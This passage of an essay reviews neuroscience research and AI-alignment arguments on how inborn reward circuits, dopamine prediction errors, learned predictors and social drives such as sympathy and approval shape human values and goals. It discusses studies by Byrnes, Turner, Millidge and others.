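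The claim that subcortical reward trains the cortex needs some care, because the best-documented change is in the connections from the cortex to the striatum. The cortical neurons that recognise a tone or a shop sign could stay the same while the striatum's response to them changes. Byrnes's version of the claim avoids this problem because his learning subsystem includes the striatum. The frontal cortex also receives dopamine, but the signal's effect there is less clear. In a news report by Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw calls it an open question where the error signals go and how different areas use them.

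The striatum also sends signals back to the dopamine neurons, and this may be how the brain calculates the error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, trained mice with an odour and no natural reward. On 75% of trials, a pulse of light after the odour made dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. Over several weeks, the mice's dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their activity began to dip when the pulse did not come. These responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The D1 cells in the accumbens responded more and more strongly to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as a stored prediction of reward should.

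The team then stimulated the D1 cells in mice that had learned no such task. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. During long, steady stimulation, it settled somewhat below its usual level. The formula predicts this lower level. If V stays at 1, γ is 0.9 and no reward comes, the error at each step is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. The subtraction therefore seems to be part of the circuit's inborn wiring, while the values that go into it are learned.

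In another experiment, mice learned to expect real water after an odour. When the researchers silenced the same part of the accumbens with a drug, the dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the expected water grew. The response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the drug removes the prediction from the calculation.

From the stimulation data, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second. At that rate, a loaf ten seconds away is worth less than 0.2% of a loaf available now, so nobody would set out on a ten-minute walk to a bakery. Another group's estimate for dopamine neurons is about 0.9, but even then the loaf's value would fall that far with a delay of about a minute. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the brain combines many neurons with different discount rates. A person walking to the bakery probably also needs a way of planning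 that doesn't depend on this loop.

The loop also does not explain where r comes from. Daw says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. For food, part of the answer is that the hunger circuit amplifies the dopamine response to it.

### Wanting, liking and learning

Schultz's review separates three things that rewards do: they produce learning, they make an animal approach and choose them, and they give pleasure. Kent Berridge, one of the two researchers behind the salt experiment, calls the second "wanting" and the third "liking". He argues that dopamine, though popularly known as the brain's pleasure chemical, is responsible for wanting. Wanting can occur without liking, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them.

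Berridge and colleagues found that rats stopped seeking food after almost all their dopamine was destroyed, but still made the mouth movements that go with pleasant tastes when sugar water touched their tongues. Dopamine therefore seems unnecessary for liking, if mouth movements are a reliable sign of it. Schultz warns that we don't know what animals feel, and that some things people enjoy may affect animals without giving them pleasure.

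Wanting and learning are harder to separate, but a new want can appear without a reward prediction error, as the salt-deprived rats showed. Learning can also happen without producing a want. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave some mice sugar water after every tone and others after only half the tones. By the end, the tone produced about the same amount of dopamine in both groups, but the second group licked less than half as often in anticipation. Two mice in that group never reliably licked at the tone, although their dopamine neurons had clearly learned to respond to it.

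A burst of dopamine could both drive learning and motivate behavior in the moment, although Schultz regards Berridge's account as at odds with the evidence that dopamine drives learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues for both roles. The sight of the bakery's sign might quicken the walker's steps today, while a better loaf than expected makes next week's visit more likely. Neither effect requires dopamine to make the bread taste good. An experiment discussed in *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) found that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem better.

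### Looking forwards or backwards

The main rival to the temporal-difference account comes from Vijay Namboodiri's group. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor et al., 2022) proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. In the model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), the animal updates its record of how often a given cue came before an important event each time such an event happens, and compares this with how often the cue occurs overall. The model treats dopamine as a signal that marks events whose causes are worth learning.

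An animal that knows how often a bell precedes food still needs to know how often food follows a bell. The model gets from one to the other with Bayes' rule:

p(food | bell) = p(bell | food) × p(food) / p(bell)

In a session of 100 short intervals, the bell might ring in 20 and food might arrive in 10. If the bell came before 8 of the 10 food deliveries, then p(bell | food) is 0.8, well above the 0.2 expected by chance, so the bell looks like a cause. The chance that food follows a bell is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.4.

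Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although all of them drank eagerly from the first drop. A prediction error should have been largest at the start, when the drops were most surprising. In another test, the researchers stopped giving a reward after a cue. The mice soon stopped licking, but the cue kept triggering dopamine release long afterwards, when its learned value should have fallen to zero.

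Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment that favours temporal difference learning. Their mice learned that water followed odour A on 75% of trials. One group then began to get extra water without warning between these trials, while another group got the same extra water after a new odour, C. In both groups, odour A now came before only half of the rewards, so a learner that looks back from rewards to the cues before them should lose confidence in odour A equally. But only the group with unannounced water licked less at odour A, and its dopamine response to the odour fell much further than the other group's.

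In the formula, unannounced water raises the value of waiting, V(now) at the moment the odour arrives. If odour A predicts water worth 0.6 after discounting and the value of waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the error at the odour falls from 0.5 to 0.3. However, this explanation works only with the right assumption about how mice understand the gaps between trials. A version of the model that left out the gaps predicted no change in either group, and a version in which mice timed the gaps perfectly predicted a fall in both. Being able to choose this assumption makes the theory harder to refute. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends ANCCR, instead suggests that mice may treat odours A and C as the same kind of cue, in which case the second group's rewards all still had a familiar cause.

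The results of Burke and colleagues, also in Namboodiri's group, are harder for the standard theory to explain. Mice that got a tone and sugar water about once a minute took 94 pairings on average to learn the connection, while mice that got them once every ten minutes took fewer than nine. Both groups needed about the same total time, so the first group apparently learned nothing extra from nine-tenths of its pairings. No single learning rate, such as the 0.1 in the table above, fits both groups. ANCCR predicts this pattern for gaps between half a minute and ten minutes, but at one reward an hour it predicted 1.3 pairings and the mice needed 3.6. The researchers could make a temporal-difference model fit roughly by scaling its learning rate to the gap between rewards, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate should scale that way.

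These findings may be compatible. A circuit could subtract one prediction from the next, as Campbell and colleagues found, while another process sets how much is learned from each error. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit experiment does not totally rule out ANCCR. Naoshige Uchida, who led the experiment, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

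Both theories leave room for innate drives to train the rest of the brain, since ANCCR also starts from events that matter to the animal without learning, such as the taste of sugar. If the temporal-difference account is right, the brain uses rewards to learn and store values, and the bakery's sign attracts the walker because it has acquired one. If ANCCR is right, the brain uses rewards to learn what causes what, and the sign attracts the walker because it leads to bread. Reward has a smaller role in the content of what the brain learns under ANCCR, because it determines which events the brain tries to explain, while the explanation comes from the animal's experience.

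### Dopamine signals without value

Some dopamine neurons seem to have little to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right depending on whether most of them were high or low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank as the mouse got used to making that turn after that sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced the sound with unfamiliar noise. The size of the reward did not affect it. The team calls this signal an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and what it was expected to do in that situation.

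When the researchers triggered extra dopamine there as a mouse turned, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice on later trials. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so the dopamine reinforced the choice without making them want or like the stimulation.

A simulated learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices. When the team added a reward prediction error, the simulation learned faster than it did from reward alone. The real mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but consistently disrupted their choices once they were getting more than about 65% right. Reward apparently selects an action first, and repetition then makes it a habit. This could explain why someone on a day off turns towards the office. Pay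 or praise may have established the route years ago, but the turn no longer depends on them. If a habit counts as a want, that makes the dependence claim harder to defend.

Dopamine can also respond to errors in predicting neutral events. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats pairs of cues without any food, with A always before B and C always before D. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine in the accumbens. The bursts faded with repetition, more so for B and D, which the rats could now predict. When the researchers reversed the order, so that B and D came first, the bursts to B and D returned at once.

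Next, the researchers followed B with food, and later played A again. The rats checked the food port more often during A than during C, although neither had ever come directly before food. They had combined something they learned without reward with what they later learned about food. When the researchers switched off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, the rats still responded to B but no longer checked the port more during A than during C. This also changed the part of the accumbens dopamine response that depended on this inference. So the cortex influences the dopamine signal as well as being influenced by it.

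If this result holds up, the claim that subcortical reward trains the cortex omits part of what subcortical neurons do and overstates the role of reward. These neurons would also help animals learn which event follows which, through signals that are not rewards and do not depend on an innate drive.

### Learning without reward

In the first half of the twentieth century, Edward Tolman and others showed that animals can learn without reinforcement. What an animal learns while exploring freely can guide it later, when there is something to gain. Much of the cortex's learning probably also happens without reinforcement. The brain predicts the next sound or the next turn in a street and learns from any error a moment later, much as a language model learns from predicting text in pretraining.

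Reward then makes some of what the animal has already learned useful. Costa's rats had learned that B follows A, along with a second pair of cues, before any food appeared. Food after B gave them a use for the first pair. Similarly, a person who has walked past a bakery for months may know its opening hours and the quickest way there before buying anything. After one good loaf, they can use that knowledge to get another.

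## How an innate drive comes to be about a learned concept

The walker came to want one particular bakery because going there led to bread, which the brain can easily recognise. Taste signals from the tongue reach the same part of the medulla in everybody, so evolution could wire a drive to them, as it seems to have done for salt. No nerve carries a signal that a friend is in debt or that a neighbour feels let down. People work such things out with learned concepts and care about them intensely, so something has to connect those concepts to the drives.

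### Concepts without an address

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines programmers who want an AI to value trees and plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes exist. But they have to write that code before training, when nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner argues, as Byrnes does, that the genome has the same problem with the cortex. It can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, their family or someone of higher status. It can specify one that responds to cute faces, though, because fibres from the retina arrive at predictable places.

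Perhaps concepts have predictable places too. If most brains learn edges first, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might form in roughly the same position relative to the others each time, and an inherited circuit could read from that position. Turner objects that people blind from birth care about other people, even though their cortex develops so differently that the circuit would read from the wrong place. This is a good argument against a circuit that finds the concept by its position relative to visual areas, but not against one that relies on hearing or touch. Turner gives a 3% chance that the genome directly reaches several thoughts of this kind, down from 8% at an earlier stage.

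A commenter on the essay objected that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts connect to older circuits as they form. For example, just thinking about an armed stranger can set off a fear reaction. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Even if the objection is right, if a concept forms during life, in a place that varies from person to person, its connection to a drive must also form during life.

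### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Turner's argument requires only that the neurons for a concept turn up in unpredictable places. Byrnes's account of the whole brain rests on a stronger premise, that the cortex learns everything from scratch, and the evidence for that is mixed.

One argument for it is based on cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. Areas that handle vision, language and planning look broadly alike under the microscope. The number of layers varies, mostly between three and six, but the differences between types of cortex are gradual. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes argues that these gradual differences suggest one learning algorithm with different settings, since a program can't be gradually turned into an unrelated one. A single learning algorithm could end up doing very different jobs if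 it received different inputs.

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested the role of input directly and published the results in 2000. They operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally supplies the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, not sounds. The map of angles was less orderly than a normal one, so the tissue was not fully interchangeable. The experiment is strong evidence that input largely determines what a patch of cortex represents, but it doesn't show whether the patch was any use before the input shaped it.

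The best evidence for this would come from newborns, because if the cortex starts out useless, everything a newborn does well must come from elsewhere. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it gradually over the first year and beyond. But evidence from babies is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since babies also stick their tongues out at flashing lights and bursts of music. Learning is also difficult to rule out, because a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb.

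The cortex does have some organisation before it has any experience. In 2025 Tal Sharf's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and their collaborators reported that neurons in human brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, fire in repeating sequences even though the organoids have never received sensory input. This is evidence against the idea that the young cortex is randomly connected. It doesn't contradict Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, because a sequence can be orderly without being useful to the animal.

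Inborn biases raise a similar problem. Objects have always had edges, so evolution might well have given the visual cortex a bias toward detecting them. Byrnes would count many such biases as part of the learning algorithm. He compares them to the design of a convolutional network, an image-recognition network whose wiring favours patterns among neighbouring pixels but whose weights start out random. That is reasonable, but a definition that allows so much inborn structure is hard to refute. The clearest counterexample would be a cortical circuit that guides useful behaviour before any learning, and Byrnes expects there may be a few minor ones. But a cortex with an inborn bias toward edges would still have to learn concepts such as "friend".

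### The heritability of values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a different objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He was criticizing shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how values grow out of crude reward circuits, which assumes that most of the brain learns from scratch. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 49%. He puts the figure for political values at about 40% and adds that growing up in the same household usually makes little difference. For some traits, heritability rises between infancy and adulthood, which would be odd if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and everything else came from experience.

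Miller also argues that if the genome had to read complex things before building them, it could not build a spine or a heart. This misses Turner's point. Chemical signals in the embryo determine where the heart forms, while the position of the neurons for "friend" depends partly on what a person has seen and heard.

The twin results are a more serious challenge, but they do not show how the genes act. Mathematical ability is heritable too, although algebra is far too recent for evolution to have built it into the brain. A gene that made approval slightly more rewarding, or learning from punishment slightly faster, could shift people's politics without building a circuit for politics. Byrnes also pointed out in reply to Miller that the innate reward function itself changes as people mature. Sex drive, for example, increases at puberty without anyone having to learn it. Heritability therefore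 rules out theories in which genes have no influence after birth, but it can't distinguish inherited values from inherited drives and learning settings that tend to produce those values.

### How a crude detector trains a predictor

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with learned predictors, which he places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives information about what the cortex is representing and predicts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal to salivate. The steering subsystem then supplies the correct value, which the predictor learns from. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone uses Byrnes's other name for these circuits, Thought Assessors, and reports that there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

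When a child first eats birthday cake, sugar on the tongue activates an inborn taste circuit in the brainstem, which starts salivation. At the same time, the cortex represents the icing, the candles and perhaps the word "cake", none of which the genome specifies. The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever was active in the cortex, in proportion to the error in its prediction. If each update closes half the gap between the prediction and an actual signal of 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first slice, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. By then the sight of cake is enough to make the child's mouth water. The predictor has learned which thoughts should produce the signal that means "salivate", and the brainstem responds to that signal without representing cake.

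So far this is much like learning values from dopamine, and it has the same weakness. If people keep mentioning cake and none arrives, the predictor keeps making errors and should learn to ignore the word. That does little harm with cake but would be dangerous with spiders. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes considers someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. An inborn detector can respond to the moving shape, but not to the knowledge that the spider is still there. If punishment could come only from the detector, the person would feel better with their eyes shut and would soon learn not to worry about spiders they can't see.

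Byrnes therefore suggests that the steering subsystem sometimes uses the prediction and reacts as if its own detector had fired. If the prediction is 0.875, the reaction is also 0.875, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change. If the subsystem ignores the prediction, the actual signal is 0, the error is −0.875 and the prediction drops by half. The brain can also switch off a predictor's learning for a while, even as it keeps making predictions. Whether the subsystem uses the prediction or the brain switches off learning, a thought can keep producing a real reward or punishment. This goes beyond ordinary value learning, in which a thought can only predict a reward that comes from somewhere else.

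The predictor also has to learn about the right thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a holiday, the person should learn to fear spiders rather than holidays. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the spider detector also seizes attention, so that thoughts about the spider replace the daydream before the predictor learns. A critic objected that the person would still learn to fear everything else in mind at the time, such as the corner of the room or someone standing nearby. Byrnes answered that attention shifts about ten times a second, so fewer things are in mind at once than the objection assumes. Some of these extra fears may be useful anyway, since a corner that had one spider may have another.

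Songbirds are the best evidence that brains can base rewards on learned material. Marblestone describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. No gene specifies that song, so the reward depends on a memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. These findings do not show that the bird's brain uses predictors of the kind Byrnes describes.

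In work from 2012 that Marblestone cites, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman used a computer model to show how crude detectors could lead to abstract concepts. They proposed that infants start with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The cause is often a hand, so the infant can use the detector's output as a training signal for recognising hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands as a training signal for learning where other people are looking. The model shows that such a sequence could work, though infants may learn some other way.

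### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes applies the same mechanism to social life. Here the inborn detectors respond to a human face, voice, gait or touch. He proposes that they activate a single steering-subsystem signal that amounts to "thinking about another person". Predictors learn to activate it even when nobody is there.

The harder problem is to detect what the other person feels. Suppose the walker delivers the promised loaf, and the neighbour opens the door looking miserable. On Byrnes's account, several things then happen within a fraction of a second:

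1. The neighbour's face activates the signal and draws the walker's attention.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from the walker's own bodily sensations. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings no longer have to match the walker's body, so they settle on what fits the neighbour, which is misery.
3. A predictor that learned from the walker's own feelings recognises the pattern and reports displeasure. Its learning is off at this moment, so it is not corrected by the fact that the walker feels fine.
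4. The steering subsystem receives "displeasure" and "thinking about another person" together, and treats the displeasure as the neighbour's.
5. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines whether this is bad or good. The walker's arousal, or bodily alertness, determines how much it matters.

Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but a formula gives the rough idea:

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

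With arousal at 2, friendliness at +1 and pleasure at −3, the neighbour's misery produces a reward of −6, and the walker wants to help. If the neighbour were an enemy, with friendliness at −1, the same misery would produce +6.

The cortex represents why the neighbour is upset, whether over an unpaid debt or an unkind remark, and the steering subsystem's inborn circuit responds only to the feeling. Byrnes infers that social instincts can't respond directly to what another person sees or believes. For example, the brainstem has no concept of a saxophone, so it can't respond directly to the fact that the neighbour is looking at one.

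The same circuit could make people want approval. When someone makes eye contact or says hello, they activate your detectors at a moment when they are thinking about you. If the circuit often fires at such moments, you will learn to want people to feel good about you in particular. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
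|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward is the pleasure a person feels when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to be suffering. Approval Reward is the pleasure a person feels when such people seem to like, admire or credit them, and the displeasure they feel when such people seem to dislike or blame them. Both can come from a thought alone, as when someone realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment.

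Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to notice that a friend is suffering, and a person can end that feeling by looking away as well as by helping. Byrnes adds that people can escape it by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or by persuading themselves that nothing is wrong. He thinks people often help anyway, partly because Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine how compassionate they look.

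Envy is harder to explain, because the formula predicts that a friend's success will be pleasant. As a commenter on *Social drives 1* observed, a friend's award can hurt even though the friend is happy, is still a friend and may not be thinking about you. The commenter quoted 1988 research by Tesser and colleagues, who held that being outperformed at something you care about is more threatening the closer you are to the winner. Byrnes could say that the friend briefly becomes an enemy, or that some other drive outweighs sympathy, and he does expect many other social drives to exist. But without an independent measure of the friend setting, it would be easy to explain away almost any counterexample in this way.

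### Empathy without a special circuit

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, thinks the basic form of empathy arises from learned reward models, without a dedicated circuit. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that the brain has to learn a model that estimates rewards for new situations, because nobody can experience the reward of every possible one. The cortex represents similar situations in similar ways. "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" share the concept of pain, since it would be wasteful to learn every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others. A reward model that has learned that "I am in pain" is bad will therefore tend to rate "you are in pain" as bad too. On this view, empathy begins as a generalisation error, which evolution later strengthened in some settings, such as parenting, and weakened in others, such as conflict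 with rivals.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the brain would soon correct the error. Tofu and feta look alike, and a child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, but the first bite would teach the child the difference. The brain should learn to distinguish watching someone eat from eating just as easily, because watching brings no taste and leaves the watcher hungry. Byrnes thinks the spillover would last less than five minutes. Suppose a small child assigns a value of 10 to being hugged and, through spillover, a value of 4 to seeing another child hugged. If the sight never brings any reward, and each sighting corrects the estimate by a tenth of the error, the value falls to about 1.4 after ten sightings and below 0.5 after twenty.

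In an earlier exchange in the comments on his essay, Millidge accepted that people often lose empathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may detect the misplaced prediction and turn it into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes also thinks the brain builds on the overlap between self and other, but they still disagree about how much empathy would exist without this extra mechanism. Byrnes's argument seems stronger to me here, since nothing in ordinary reward learning would preserve a prediction that keeps failing.

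Concern for others may persist without a special circuit to preserve it. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that for a young animal that can't look after itself, other animals' well-being does predict its own, so the prediction would not keep failing. Byrnes objected that people drop other childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change. On the commenter's theory, adults should stop caring how their parents feel once they no longer depend on them.

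### Telling the accounts apart

Much of the evidence for empathy in animals fits both accounts. Millidge cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. But rats might dislike the sound of another rat's distress, or enjoy the sound of its relief, and then neither account would be needed to explain this behavior. Neurons that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it also fit both accounts, because Millidge and Byrnes both expect the brain to represent self and other in overlapping ways.

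Millidge also describes a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents. Their brains at first responded to the pain of both groups, and then the response to the other group's pain diminished. This looks like automatic empathy followed by learned suppression. But Byrnes's circuit could produce much the same sequence, because it also has to register a feeling before the friend setting can determine what to do with it.

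Other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If sympathy needs a dedicated circuit | If sympathy is spillover from reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing a small group of cells in the hypothalamus | Could remove sympathy and leave learning about the animal's own rewards intact | Should not remove sympathy alone |
| Testing solitary mammals with an ordinary cortex | Some species might have almost no sympathy | All should have at least a little |
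| Repeatedly showing an animal another's pleasure, with no benefit to itself | The response should last as long as the animal pays attention | The response should fade |

The last of these is difficult to test, because an animal or person can learn to stop paying attention. Someone who sees people punched in the stomach every day may stop wincing because the prediction has faded, or because wincing is unpleasant and they have learned to think about something else. Psychopathy is also hard to interpret. Millidge argues that it involves broader problems with emotion and with learning from punishment, as we would expect if the reward model were faulty. But in Byrnes's formula, unusually low arousal would also reduce sympathy.

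The hypothalamus contains circuits for some social drives, at least in mice. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory that identified neurons involved in an unpleasant state, resembling loneliness, that makes isolated mice seek company. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* discusses how company may change from attractive to unpleasant as isolation continues. But a drive for company doesn't require an animal to detect what its companions feel, as sympathy does.

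Nobody has yet found the neurons for "thinking about another person" or for the friend setting. Byrnes guesses that the first group is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because many cell groups there take part in social behaviour, and that the second is somewhere nearby. He is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, less so about the role of attention, and describes the specific social circuits he proposes as oversimplified at best. He suggests finding the neurons that detect faces, tracing where their fibres go, and studying those targets one by one.

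## Goals people set by thinking and values they learn from others

The social circuits that Byrnes proposes would shape what a person cares about over years, but people can also take up a goal in seconds. Someone who reads the crossword clue "rich French bread, seven letters" starts to care mildly about solving it before any drive has had time to become attached to that outcome. Active goals like this one, and the endorsed values that people reach by reflection, are the strongest evidence for the view that human goals are located in the cortex.

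### A picture that works as a reward

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) tested whether an outcome can work as a reward just because someone has called it the goal. University students learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two unfamiliar abstract patterns, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct answer made the goal pattern appear. In one version, both patterns changed on every trial, so no pattern could gain value through repeated pairing with success.

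In that version, the 90 students in the analysis chose the right key 67% of the time with patterns and 80% with points, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They had little trouble recognising the patterns, since they responded correctly to 95% of the outcomes in the blocks with patterns. Molinaro and Collins suggest that keeping a goal in mind uses up working memory, the limited store for what a person is currently thinking about, and leaves less of it for learning the keys.

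Their other experiments support this. When students saw the same pair of patterns for the whole session, accuracy rose to 77%, and they came to like the goal pattern more than the other one. Learning got steadily worse as the number of pairs in a block increased from one to four. In another experiment the outcomes were eight simple figures, and students learned better when one feature identified the goals (for example, all the goals were filled in) than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Molinaro and Collins infer that people gradually reduce a goal to a simple rule they can apply with little effort. If so, people can build small reward functions by thinking, which is a problem for any theory that restricts rewards to things that inborn circuits recognise and things that experience has paired with them.

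But the goal pattern may have given the students information without being rewarding. A student who sees it knows that the key was right and can remember that. Molinaro and Collins expect working memory to contribute to the learning they measured, and behaviour alone cannot separate the two explanations. They do cite earlier work in which learning from such outcomes engaged subcortical reward circuits. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* also describes a study in which the midbrain became more active when people merely learned that an answer was correct. A goal that someone has just adopted can therefore probably activate the reward system. It may still depend on a drive, such as a desire for the experimenter's approval, which would give a student a reason to care about whatever the experimenter calls a goal.

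Brain scan studies often can't separate goals from rewards, because researchers usually ask volunteers to choose what they like best. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports an experiment in which researchers sometimes asked for the worst option instead. Activity in regions associated with value tracked how well the options fitted the current goal, while separate activity tracked how rewarding the options were overall. Some of what neuroscientists have taken for a reward signal may therefore be a signal of success at the task.

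### Value as distance from a goal

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, begin with a puzzle that they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out how good it is. They accept that inborn mechanisms do this for hunger and fatigue. For more complicated aims they extend the homeostatic theory, in which reward is movement towards a set point. People, they suggest, also learn set points for such things as financial security, moral worth and professional status. In one simple version of their formula, a and b are the distances from two such set points:

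δ = √(a² + b²)

value = δ before − δ after

Their example is a high school student who decides to become a lawyer and then has to choose between studying and seeing friends. Suppose an evening spent on either reduces that shortfall by 1.

| Shortfall in law | Shortfall in friendship | Value of studying | Value of going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

A student begins by studying for her exams. Later, when she seems more likely to pass, an evening out is worth more to her. She never has to compare the lifetime rewards of every possible career, which Juechems and Summerfield consider impossible to calculate.

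In some everyday situations, people seem to judge how they are doing against a target they have set. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) notes that marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the time they were aiming for. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked how much each choice evened up the two numbers. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, further up the same surface, tracked how uneven they were. However, the payment rule made balance the best strategy, so the result shows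 that the brain can track distance from a goal, but not that people pursue a career in the same way.

The theory has trouble explaining where the set points come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that a person chose the goal for its reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that basic needs lead to simple goals, and that more complex goals arise as means to those. They suggest that other goals come from friends and advertising, and that some of the process may be arbitrary, but they admit that they do not know how people compute their goals. Molinaro and Collins discuss the same circularity in their review and think goals and reward may really depend on each other in this way, since reaching a goal is rewarding and makes people more likely to choose it again. That could explain why a goal persists but not how it started, which may still require innate drives.

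### Choosing a goal and sticking to it

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While choosing, they carefully weigh benefits against drawbacks. Once they have chosen, they mainly value progress towards the goal, and each step releases some dopamine. An airline passenger can therefore play solitaire for hours without having judged it a good use of the time. If progress stalls for long enough, the person reconsiders the plan and eventually the goal.

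In this model, a goal combines an outcome that matters to the person, a way of perceiving progress and a plan of action. Hunger can lead someone to adopt the goal of eating, but it is not a goal by this definition, and they can ignore it while they finish something else. Planning works backwards from the outcome, for example from bread to the bakery to the street that leads there. O'Reilly and colleagues propose this because they think imagining every possible action and its results would soon become unmanageable.

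Some evidence suggests that adopting a goal changes how rewards feel. In *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, participants in a goal-setting condition reported less boredom and more pleasure when they gained rewards. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, measured commitment more directly, using a fishing game in which volunteers chose on each turn between different amounts of octopus, crab and fish to add to a net. Volunteers earned a reward only when they filled a net, and a net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to empty it first.

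The 30 volunteers tended to stick with their current catch longer than a nearly optimal strategy would, and this bias grew as the net filled. As it filled, tempting offers of another catch lost influence on their choices faster than collapses in the supply of the current one did. In a separate task, they also remembered the current target's position on a screen more accurately than the other targets' positions, although they knew their accuracy could not affect later offers.

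Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked progress even between decisions, and the people in whom this tracking was stronger persisted more. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was the only region where damage predicted less persistence. The five patients with damage there filled their nets faster than the other patients, and no more slowly than healthy people of the same age. They could evidently still pursue a goal, but they gave it up more readily when it stopped being worthwhile. This is a small group, though the scans of healthy volunteers had implicated the same region.

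### Where the brain holds an active goal

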